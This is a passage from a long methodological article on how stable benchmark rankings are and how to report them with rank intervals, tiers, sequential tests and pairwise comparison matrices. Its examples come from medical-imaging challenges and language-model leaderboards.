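The 21% for the 2015 competitions is the share of tasks in which the winner never lost first place, whereas the 30.5% for SWE-bench Verified is the share of samples in which one entry came first. An entry that came first in 99% of samples would not count toward the 21%. The winners of LNQ 2023 and of the stable Decathlon task would both count, since all three studies drew 1,000 samples of the original size. Their ranking rules still differ, and counting significant wins makes it easier to stay first because methods can tie for first.

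The samples from SWE-bench Verified had 268 tasks, fewer than the test set, so the ranking looks less stable than it would in an ordinary bootstrap, which uses full-size samples. The effect is small for entries with nearly equal scores. If a leader and the third entry disagree on 10% of the tasks, the leader wins in 58% of the smaller samples and would win in 61% of full-size ones. The effect is larger when scores are further apart. If the leader and the fourth entry also disagree on 10% of the tasks, the fourth entry wins in 18% of the smaller samples but would win in only 10% of full-size ones. An ordinary bootstrap would therefore give narrower rank intervals and might put fewer entries in the top tier.

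That audit used the same procedure on all 14 benchmarks, so their results are roughly comparable. But its rule for the sample size takes two thirds of the tasks from a benchmark of 50 and only half from one of 988, so the results understate how much less stable the small benchmarks are.

Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so 98% agreement corresponds to a mean tau of 0.96. Comparing this with the median tau of 1 from LNQ 2023 would still be misleading, because the two studies had different numbers of methods and both measures rise when a benchmark includes weak methods that always finish last. For example, three methods with one undecided pair have a mean tau of 0.67. Adding five methods that are clearly worse, and clearly different from each other, raises it to 0.96, although the original pair is still undecided.

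### Does a steadier rule give a better ranking?

Maier-Hein and colleagues also applied different ranking rules to the same bootstrap samples and compared how often the winner stayed first. It did so more often when they averaged scores before ranking, and when they used the mean instead of the median. Both differences were highly significant over the 56 tasks, but the p-values are probably too small, because the tasks came from at most 13 competitions and those in one competition often share teams. The mean's advantage is still to be expected when scores are close to normal, because the median's standard error is then about 25% larger than the mean's.

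A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct, since an alphabetical list of the teams would be perfectly stable. A stable rule may also be easier to exploit, as the researchers in the same study found when they examined missing results. Some organisers average each team's scores over only the cases for which it submitted a result, so a team can raise its average by withholding its failures. The researchers simulated this by deleting all of an algorithm's results with a Dice coefficient below 0.5, assuming that a team could spot most of these by eye. A quarter of the 419 losing entries would have come first this way, and in 9% of the tasks every team could have won.

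Ranking teams within each case stops them from gaining by omitting results, because a team with no result takes last place on that case. Organisers who prefer to average can score a missing result as zero, as Wiesenfarth and colleagues did for the Decathlon. That works for the Dice coefficient, where zero is the worst score, but not for the Hausdorff distance, which has no worst possible value. Ranking within each case may therefore be safer for distance metrics, even though it produces less stable rankings.

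LNQ 2023 compared four ranking rules, which took the mean or the median either before or after ranking, and the order changed only where teams tied. But on the Decathlon task with ten cases, ranking by mean Dice gave a considerably different order from ranking by the number of significant wins. Wiesenfarth and colleagues suspect that three cases on which the algorithms' scores differed widely caused the difference.

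Maier-Hein and colleagues also found tasks where the bootstrap ranking varied greatly even though the winner was highly significantly better than the runner-up, and others where the reverse was true. One possible reason is that a test and a ranking give different weights to the same cases, as described in the previous section. Another is that first place depends on all the competing methods, while the test compared only the top two.

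### Other annotators

Bootstrapping the test cases treats their labels as certain, but experts often disagree about the labels. Four of the 2015 tasks had outlines from more than one annotator, which allowed 13 comparisons between rankings based on two different annotators' outlines.

| Metric | Comparisons with different rankings | Lowest tau |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 2 of 13 | 0.78 |
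| Hausdorff distance | 6 of 13 | −0.02 |
| HD95 | 8 of 13 | 0.07 |

A tau near zero means the two rankings agreed no better than random orders would. The Dice coefficient compares areas, so small disagreements about a border hardly affect it, whereas a Hausdorff distance can depend on a single point. That may explain why rankings by Dice changed less. But ten of the 13 comparisons come from one task with five annotators, so the percentages may not hold for other tasks.

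Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement another way in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, by redrawing the annotations used to evaluate image classifiers for skin lesions and chest X-rays. Benchmarks usually turn several opinions into one label by majority vote, so an image that six out of ten experts call diseased counts the same as one that all ten call diseased. Lionetti and colleagues instead use "soft" versions of the AUC and average precision, in which the first image counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one.

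The change can separate classifiers that look equal under majority labels. Suppose that all experts call image 1 diseased, 60% call image 2 diseased, and 40% call image 3 diseased. One classifier ranks the images 1, 2, 3 from most to least suspicious, and another ranks them 2, 1, 3. Both have an ordinary AUC of 1 because they rank the two images with majority-positive labels above the negative one. The first classifier's soft AUC is 0.20 higher because it ranks the unanimous case first.

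Lionetti and colleagues redrew the annotations of every image 1,000 times and reranked four classifiers each time. The rankings stayed significantly closer to the original with soft average precision than with ordinary average precision in eight of nine tasks, but with soft AUC than with ordinary AUC in only three. These tests treat the 1,000 draws as observations, so the number of significant results depends partly on the number of draws.

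They also ranked ten models from a public chest X-ray leaderboard by both kinds of metric. Switching from the ordinary to the soft AUC changed the leader for two of five findings. For an enlarged heart, the first model dropped to sixth and the fourth rose to first. However, all ten soft AUCs were between 0.822 and 0.836, so testing on a different set of patients might have changed the order just as much.

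### Other metrics and prompts

A small change of metric can change a ranking greatly. In one of the 2015 tasks, the algorithm ranked last of ten by the Hausdorff distance came first by HD95. On the chest X-ray leaderboard, the model with the best AUC for an enlarged heart (0.947) had the worst average precision, 0.599 against at least 0.840 for the others. It probably gave very high scores to a few healthy patients, which lowers average precision sharply but barely affects the AUC. More test cases would not necessarily resolve such a reversal, because the metrics measure different things.

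A model's rank can also change between related data sets. *Scaling up self-supervised learning for improved surgical foundation models* (Jaspers, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) compares ten models that analyse surgical video. EndoViT, an earlier model, has the best Dice coefficient for outlining structures in gallbladder operations. On a second gallbladder data set, where the task is to recognise whether the surgeon has a safe view, it ranks eighth by one metric and ninth by another.

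Language models' scores also vary with the wording of their instructions, or prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested this on six embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for use in search or classification. The leaderboard it studied runs each model with a single prompt per data set. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had language models write about 40 reasonable prompts for each of 11 data sets, three of which were classification tasks, and ran every model with all of them. The standard deviation of a model's scores across prompts was typically 2% to 6% of the mean, but reached 30% to 45% for some models on individual data sets.

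A developer who picked the best prompts for bge-large while the other models kept their defaults could move it from fifth place to third. Someone who chose the prompts for all six models could put any of them first, even the one ranked last by default, by giving its rivals their worst prompts. These results show the most that manipulation could change the rankings, not how often rankings change, so we can't compare them with a bootstrap share. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen do report similar trends with randomly chosen prompts.

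Choosing the best prompt by its test score is also subject to the winner's curse. If 40 prompts were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about 2.2 standard deviations above their mean, on average. Most of the models had leaderboard scores above the median for their prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this need not be deliberate, because a developer may report whichever prompt worked best during development.

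### Other training runs

Retraining a model changes its weights and its mistakes, even if the method stays the same. Bootstrapping the test cases does not capture this variation. Jaspers and colleagues give some idea of its size, because they trained each model several times, usually on five different portions of the training data, and tested every version on the same images.

On the gallbladder videos, EndoViT's median Dice coefficient was 0.73, and its training runs ranged from 0.66 to 0.73. SurgeNetXL, the researchers' own model, had a median of 0.70 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Each model's range was more than twice as wide as the gap between their medians, so comparing one run of each could easily have reversed their order. On images from oesophagus operations, all five runs of SurgeNetXL scored 0.69 or 0.70, and no other model had a median above 0.67. The training data and random starting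 points both varied between runs, and the ranges would probably be narrower if only the starting points had changed.

SurgeNetXL ranked first or second on every data set and metric in a bootstrap of the test images. The bootstrap probably exaggerates its stability, because the independent units are patients, and the 1,280 test images from gallbladder operations come from only four patients, too few for a useful bootstrap.

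Changing the training procedure can move models further. Lionetti and colleagues first trained only a simple classifier on top of four standard image networks, then retrained the whole networks. The network with the best AUC changed for two of the three chest X-ray findings they tested both ways. For a collapsed lung, the network that had ranked first dropped to third, and its AUC fell from 0.760 to 0.399. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so the test set may have contained too few positive cases for any ranking to be reliable.

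A calculation shows how training variation can undermine a ranking that looks secure. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 7% of 10,000 test images and the gap in their accuracy is 0.6 points. The paired standard error is 0.26 points, and the leader wins in about 99% of bootstrap samples. Now suppose that retraining either method would change its true accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If each method has had only one training run, the variance of the gap between the methods is

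0.26² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.25,

which gives a standard error of 0.50 points. The lead is then only 1.2 standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.12. More test images would reduce only the first term. Even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.42 points, whereas averaging five training runs per method on the original 10,000 images would lower it to about 0.33.

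## How should methods be compared when their ranking is unstable?

The right comparison depends on what the result is for. A hospital choosing one classifier needs to know which methods could still be the best, and can then choose among them on cost or speed. A researcher who claims that a new method beats a baseline needs to estimate the gap between the two and its uncertainty, and can ignore the other methods' ranks. Organisers ranking a whole field need a statement that holds for every method at once. Someone with a new data set needs a forecast of each method's rank there, which may differ much from its rank on the existing data.

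### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

A rank interval is the range of ranks that the data leave plausible for a method. The construction used here goes back to the statistician Sture Holm (2013), and Neuhof and Benjamini apply it to leaderboards. It starts with a one-sided test for every ordered pair of the k methods. The significant results then limit where each method can stand:

best possible rank = 1 + number of methods significantly better than it

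worst possible rank = k − number of methods significantly worse than it.

A method that is truly worse than two others can rank no higher than third. A rank interval can therefore be wrong only if at least one significant win is false, and Holm's correction over all the tests keeps the probability of that at 5% or less.

Suppose five classifiers label the same images, and the paired standard error of every gap is 0.84 points.

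| Method | Accuracy | Interval (joint guarantee) | Interval (separate guarantees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 85.0% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 83.8% | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| D | 82.8% | 2 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 79.8% | 5 | 5 |

For the joint guarantee, Holm's thresholds for the 20 tests start at 0.0025. Five wins are significant: A over D, and A, B, C and D over E. D therefore has one method significantly above it and one significantly below, so its rank interval runs from 1 + 1 = 2 to 5 − 1 = 4. A's lead over C and B's lead over D, both 2.2 points, have p = 0.0044 and narrowly miss the next threshold, 0.0033.

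The last column treats each method separately. For each, the analyst applies Holm's correction at the 2.5% level to the four tests of whether another method is better, and again to the four tests of whether another is worse. The thresholds now start at 0.00625, so both 2.2-point gaps are significant and the intervals shrink. Each interval has at least a 95% chance of being right, but the chance that all five are right may be lower.

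Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) point out in *Confident Feature Ranking* that this weaker guarantee is not enough for someone who picks a method after looking at the table. Their paper ranks the inputs of a prediction model by importance, but the statistics are the same. The top-ranked method is the one most likely to have benefited from chance, but a joint guarantee still holds after such a choice. It also gives the user a shortlist, made up of the methods whose best possible rank is 1, which includes the truly best method with a probability of at least 95%.

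In the example the shortlist is A, B and C, but two-sided tests with Holm's correction shorten it to A and B. In the same paper, Neuhof and Benjamini say that these tests would probably also work well if the differences are roughly normal. Only ten tests are then needed, and the two gaps of 2.2 points are significant (p = 0.0088, against thresholds of 0.010 and 0.0125). All five methods get the narrower intervals with a joint guarantee, and the examples below use these intervals.

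Anyone reusing the published formulas should check whether rank 1 is the best or the worst. Neuhof and Benjamini give the best method the highest rank, so the lower end of their interval is one plus the number of methods significantly worse. Subtracting each rank from k + 1 converts it to the convention used here. One of their later papers defines the true rank with 1 as best but gives the interval formula with the highest number as best, so it is worth testing the code on data with an obvious winner.

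The choice of test also matters. Neuhof and Benjamini use paired t-tests and mention the Wilcoxon test as a more robust substitute. But Wilcoxon results can be circular, as in the earlier example with three kinds of scan, where each method significantly beats one rival and loses to the other. Counting wins would then give all three methods a rank interval from 2 to 2. Tests of the mean difference, such as the paired t-test, can't produce such a cycle.

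### The unit behind the interval

The same scores can give very narrow or very wide intervals, depending on what the analyst treats as an independent observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show this with 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They took 100 questions from each subject and used results for 100 wordings of the prompt, giving 570,000 combinations of question and wording.

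When every combination was treated as an independent unit, the tests separated the models clearly and the intervals shrank to single ranks. When scores were averaged within each subject and the 57 subjects were the units, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. With the prompt wordings as units, the models again appeared clearly separated, even when only 57 wordings were used, so the number of units does not explain the difference.

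The average gap between any two models is the same in all three analyses, but each analysis supports a different claim. The first describes this particular set of questions and prompts, the second supports a claim about new subjects, and the third supports one about new wordings for the same subjects. Most leaderboard readers probably want to know about new subjects, for which the ranking is least certain.

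### Predicting ranks on a new data set

A rank interval for average performance narrows as data accumulate, but a prediction interval for a new data set may not, because the methods' true ranks differ from problem to problem. Neuhof and Benjamini build prediction intervals from N existing data sets as follows.

1. Compute every method's rank interval on each data set.
2. For each method, sort the N lower ends from smallest to largest, and do the same with the N upper ends.
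3. Choose a miss rate a. Take the lower end at position (N + 1)a/2, rounded down, and the upper end at position (N + 1)(1 − a/2), rounded up.

The argument requires the new data set to come from the same population as the old ones. The lower end of its interval is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list of lower ends, so it falls below the chosen lower end with probability at most a/2. Similarly, its upper end falls above the chosen upper end with probability at most a/2. If the interval for each data set misses the method's true rank there with probability 5%, the prediction interval covers the true rank on the new data set with probability at least 1 − a − 0.05.

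They applied this to TabArena, a benchmark of prediction methods for data in tables, with 44 models and 51 data sets. They set a to 0.5, so each prediction interval runs from the 13th smallest lower end to the 39th smallest upper end. This guarantees only 45% coverage. Coverage in their simulations was higher, at 73% to 82% with 200 results per model and uncorrelated, untied models, but a user should still expect a fair number of misses. Guaranteeing 90% would need a = 0.05. With 51 data sets, that means taking the smallest lower end and the largest upper end, so one unusual data set could decide either end of the interval.

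TabArena ranks the models by Elo rating, which puts one version of the nearest-neighbour method above five other models. The prediction intervals put every version of that method at the bottom, because it did badly on nearly all the data sets. The ranking from the prediction intervals is more useful to someone with a new data set.

Methods with the same prediction interval can behave differently on single data sets, as CatBoost, which combines decision trees, and RealMLP, a neural network, do. CatBoost's intervals on single data sets are mostly wide, so its rank is often uncertain. RealMLP's are narrow on some data sets and wide on others. Neuhof and Benjamini note that RealMLP's intervals are narrower on regression problems, and infer that it would probably beat CatBoost on a new regression problem. That doesn't follow from the width alone, since an interval can be narrow around a poor rank.

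The intervals for single data sets may also be too narrow, because the t-tests treat cross-validation scores as independent even though the training sets overlap.

### Tiers

Readers often prefer a few groups to a long list of intervals. Xu and colleagues form tiers by working down the leaderboard, starting the first tier with the top model. Each later model joins the current tier if at least one rank lies in its interval and in the intervals of all the models already in that tier. Otherwise it starts a new tier. Requiring a common rank prevents a long chain in which each model overlaps only with its neighbours. Xu and colleagues use 80% bootstrap intervals, but the rule works with any rank intervals.

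The tiers can depend on whether the rule starts from the top or the bottom of the ranking. In the example with five classifiers, the rank intervals are 1 to 2 for A, 1 to 3 for B, 2 to 4 for C, 3 to 4 for D, and 5 for E. Starting from the top puts A, B and C in the first tier, because they share rank 2, and gives D and E a tier each. Starting from the bottom puts E in its own tier, groups B, C and D because they share rank 3, and leaves A alone in the top tier.

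The tiers do not show whether two methods differ significantly. The top-down version puts A and C together although A significantly beats C, and it separates C from D although their gap of 1.0 points is not significant. Xu and colleagues say that their tiers represent unresolved rankings, not equal performance. They prove that the rule finds the right groups as the number of tasks grows, but the proof relies on the same idealised assumption of exact ties as their bootstrap result.

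Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, use a definition that needs no starting point. A method's tier is one plus the length of the longest chain of significant wins above it. In the example, nobody significantly beats A or B, so they are in tier 1. C and D are in tier 2, because A beats both but neither beats the other. E is in tier 3, because A beats C and C beats E. If no significant win is false, a method's true rank can't be better than its tier number. Here too, different tiers don't imply a significant difference, since B and C don't differ significantly. A method with hardly any data would also be in tier 1, because no rival could significantly beat it.

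### Intervals for results that are still arriving

The usual 5% error rate applies to one analysis at a sample size fixed in advance. But people watch a leaderboard while the evaluation runs and stop when the order looks clear, and each look is another chance of declaring a false winner. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and computed ordinary rank intervals at 200 points during the evaluation. At least one interval was wrong at some point in 30% of runs with exact McNemar tests and in 51% with a normal approximation. At a single planned look, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

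The proposed intervals stay valid however often analysts check the results. For each ordered pair of methods, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and, on every test item, stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on the first method outscoring the second. With right-or-wrong scores, the money is multiplied by 1 + λ when only the first method is right, multiplied by 1 − λ when only the second is right, and otherwise unchanged. If the first method is not truly better, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the gambler's money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. An analyst can therefore check after every item whether the money has reached 20 units and treat that as a 5% test. Because the best stake depends on the unknown gap between the methods, the procedure averages the money of five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%.

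The drawback of the betting test is that it gives weaker evidence than a sign test from the same data. In an earlier example, two classifiers disagreed on ten pictures and one of them was right on eight, which gave a one-sided p-value of 0.055. The five gamblers would have an average of 2.9 units on those pictures, equivalent to a p-value of 0.35. To reach significance, the betting test needs eleven wins in a row, whereas a sign test needs five.

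Comparing several methods requires a higher threshold. The simplest correction multiplies the threshold by the number of ordered pairs. Five methods form 20 ordered pairs, so the threshold rises from 20 units to 400, which takes nineteen straight wins to reach instead of nine. Khosravi and Huo improve on this by testing whole orderings of the methods. They discard an ordering when the average fortune of all the gamblers who should be losing if it is correct reaches 20 units, then report what the remaining orderings have in common.

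They measured this drawback on the 20 highest-scoring language models in a public collection. Halfway through MMLU, the method had settled half of the 190 pairs. Each unsettled pair widens both models' rank intervals by one place, so intervals from counting wins at that point would span about ten of the 20 ranks on average. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the method had settled almost no pairs, and nearly every model could still have held any rank. With one planned look at the halfway point, however, it settled at least as many pairs as the strongest conventional procedure on five of six benchmarks, and four percentage points fewer on the sixth. Conventional procedures settle more pairs at earlier looks.

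These results concern the ranking on the full benchmark, which will be known exactly once every item is scored. The ranking gets easier to determine as the evaluation goes on, because the remaining items can change the scores less and less. Claims about new items need the version of the method for samples from a population, which lacks this advantage.

The method can save a lot of computing when the question is narrow. Finding the top three of 395 models on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from the boundary and their evaluation could stop early. The list of models must be fixed at the start, and the items must come in random order.

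### A table, an order or a partial order

Some researchers prefer to show pairwise comparisons instead of an overall ranking. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose the Multi-Comparison Matrix, a grid in which each cell gives the mean difference between two methods, the number of wins, ties and losses, and a Wilcoxon p-value. The methods are listed by mean score, so adding or removing one doesn't change the order of the others or the cells that compare them. A shorter version compares only a new method with existing ones, which is enough to support a claim about how it compares with a baseline.

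Their example covers five classifiers of time series on 108 data sets. Three of its rows show why the extra numbers help:

| Comparison | Mean difference (points) | Wins, ties, losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET over H-InceptionTime | 1.27 | 60, 12, 36 | 0.015 |
| ROCKET over InceptionTime | 0.41 | 58, 7, 43 | 0.155 |
| H-InceptionTime over InceptionTime | 0.33 | 51, 21, 36 | 0.049 |

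The smallest of these mean differences is significant at the 5% level, while a larger one is not. A ranking with significance marks would hide how similar the two cases are.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues leave the p-values uncorrected because, as described earlier, a correction makes the result for one pair of classifiers depend on which others are in the comparison. To demonstrate this dependence, they took four classifiers and added every set of four others from a pool of 19. The original four showed four different patterns of significant differences, depending on which classifiers were added. They add that a proper correction would have to count every variant that the researchers tried and discarded. Since researchers tune their methods on the same public data sets, they suggest reading the p-value as a description of those data, not as a prediction for new data sets.

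These are good reasons to print the raw p-values, but they don't justify ignoring the number of tests. In the example above, eight of the ten pairs have p-values below 0.05, and six remain significant after Holm's correction. A paper can do both by printing the raw values and marking the ones that remain significant after correction.

Comparisons in time-series classification now often show the matrix next to the older critical difference diagram, which orders methods by mean rank. The two can disagree. *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison, reports that the classifier WEASEL 2.0 has more pairwise wins than RDST and QUANT but a worse mean rank among the eight finalists. Readers can see the conflict when both displays are shown, but they still have to decide which one fits their question. *A Standardized Benchmark for Skeleton-Based Rehabilitation Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2025)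 uses only the matrix for its nine models and orders them by average performance.

A full table of pairwise comparisons adds little to a ranking when nearly all the gaps are significant. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares nine language models on about 160 accounting tasks and finds 34 of the 36 gaps significant. The two exceptions are between neighbours in the ranking, with gaps of 1.2 points (95% interval −2.9 to 5.1) and 1.9 points (−1.6 to 5.4). A ranked list with those two pairs bracketed would give nearly the same information. The paper uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones to 5%. One or two false results among the 34 would be within that limit, so rank intervals with a joint guarantee need Holm's stricter rule.

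A single order with rank intervals is easier to read. *TraceDance* (2026) ranks nine language models by their pass rate over 107 small benchmarks and resamples the benchmarks 5,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 comes first in 99.9% of the samples, four models have rank intervals within places 2 to 5, and the other four have intervals within places 6 to 9. The paper describes these as three groups.

The boundary between the second and third groups is weaker than it looks. The fifth model leads the sixth by 3.7 points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 6.4, which implies a two-sided p-value of about 0.008. Even if the other 23 gaps between groups all passed Holm's correction, this one would fail because its p-value is above the threshold of 0.0038. The fifth model could therefore rank sixth. As explained earlier, bootstrap rank intervals are also too narrow when methods are nearly tied.

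A partial order lists only the significant wins and leaves every other pair open. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair resolved if the confidence interval for its difference excludes zero. In the example with five classifiers, the partial order has A above C, D and E; B above D and E; and C and D above E. The partial order is the most accurate of these displays and gives more information than the rank intervals, which overlap for A and C although A significantly beats C. But its diagram becomes unreadable with dozens of methods. For most benchmarks, the best main display is probably a list ordered by score with joint rank intervals, with the pairwise table in an appendix for anyone choosing between two methods.

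### A procedure for a classifier benchmark

The steps below assume that each method has a score on the same test cases.

1. **Decide on the claim before looking at the test scores.** Write down the metric, the list of methods, the pairs to compare and the smallest gap that would matter. If the claim concerns one new method and two baselines, plan two comparisons and correct for two.
2. **Choose the independent unit.** Ask what someone repeating the study would draw again: patients, pictures, prompts or whole data sets. Average each method's scores within a unit, or draw whole units in a bootstrap.
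3. **Order the methods by their score on the full test set.** Use the mean score for a per-case metric and the metric itself for a set-level one. If the units are data sets with scores on different scales, order by mean rank instead, and add the pairwise results.
4. **Test the same quantity that sets the order.** Use an exact McNemar test for right-or-wrong scores on independent cases and a paired t-test for graded scores. For a set-level metric such as the AUC, divide the observed gap by its bootstrap standard error. Never treat the bootstrap samples as observations in a Wilcoxon test.
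5. **Correct for the number of comparisons and count the significant wins.** This gives the rank intervals. To ask whether gaps are large enough to matter, test whether each one exceeds the smallest useful gap instead of zero. If anyone will look at the results before the evaluation ends and might stop early, use intervals that allow for this.
6. **Check what the test cases can't show.** Retrain the methods several times if possible, and include the variation between runs in the standard error.
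7. **Report gaps and intervals with the ranks.** Publish the scores for every case, so that others can add a method or apply a different rule.

The wording of a conclusion should suit the purpose of the comparison. For the five classifiers, a fair summary would be: "A had the highest accuracy, 86.0%, and was significantly better than C, D and E. Its lead over B was 1.0 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 2.6), so the test does not show which of the two is better." The data do not support calling A "the best method" or calling A and B "equally good".

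*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar practice. Its benchmark tests whether language models can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. The best model scores 95.6%, and the paper describes the top three model families as "statistically indistinguishable" under paired tests instead of naming a winner. Reporting the gaps between scores and their intervals would be safer still.

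Sometimes a method ranks below one that it significantly beats. The first remedy is to base the order and the test on the same quantity, as in step 4. If a Wilcoxon test still favours the lower-ranked method, the report should give both results, for example, "A did better on nine of ten scans, but B had the higher mean score because A missed most of one tumour." The order should follow the quantity named in step 1, because choosing between the two results afterwards would let researchers pick their winner.

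### Software

No single package covers the whole procedure. The R package challengeR, from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), takes per-case scores and produces the bootstrap rankings, blob plots and significance maps described earlier. DKFZ's *Rankings Reloaded* offers the same analysis through a web page for people who don't use R.

The R package csranks computes rank intervals, the sets of possible ranks, for one method or for all methods jointly. It also computes a set that should contain the true top five. Its inputs are estimates and their covariances, so it can handle set-level metrics if the analyst bootstraps them first. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that csranks assumes normality and does not suit small samples. Their Python code computes rank intervals for single data sets and prediction intervals for new ones.

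Python code is also available for the Multi-Comparison Matrix, and it takes a table with one row per method and one column per data set. Khosravi and Huo have released code for intervals that stay valid when results are checked repeatedly. pROC computes the paired bootstrap test in step 4 for comparing two AUCs, which leaves the analyst to apply Holm's correction to the p-values and count the wins.
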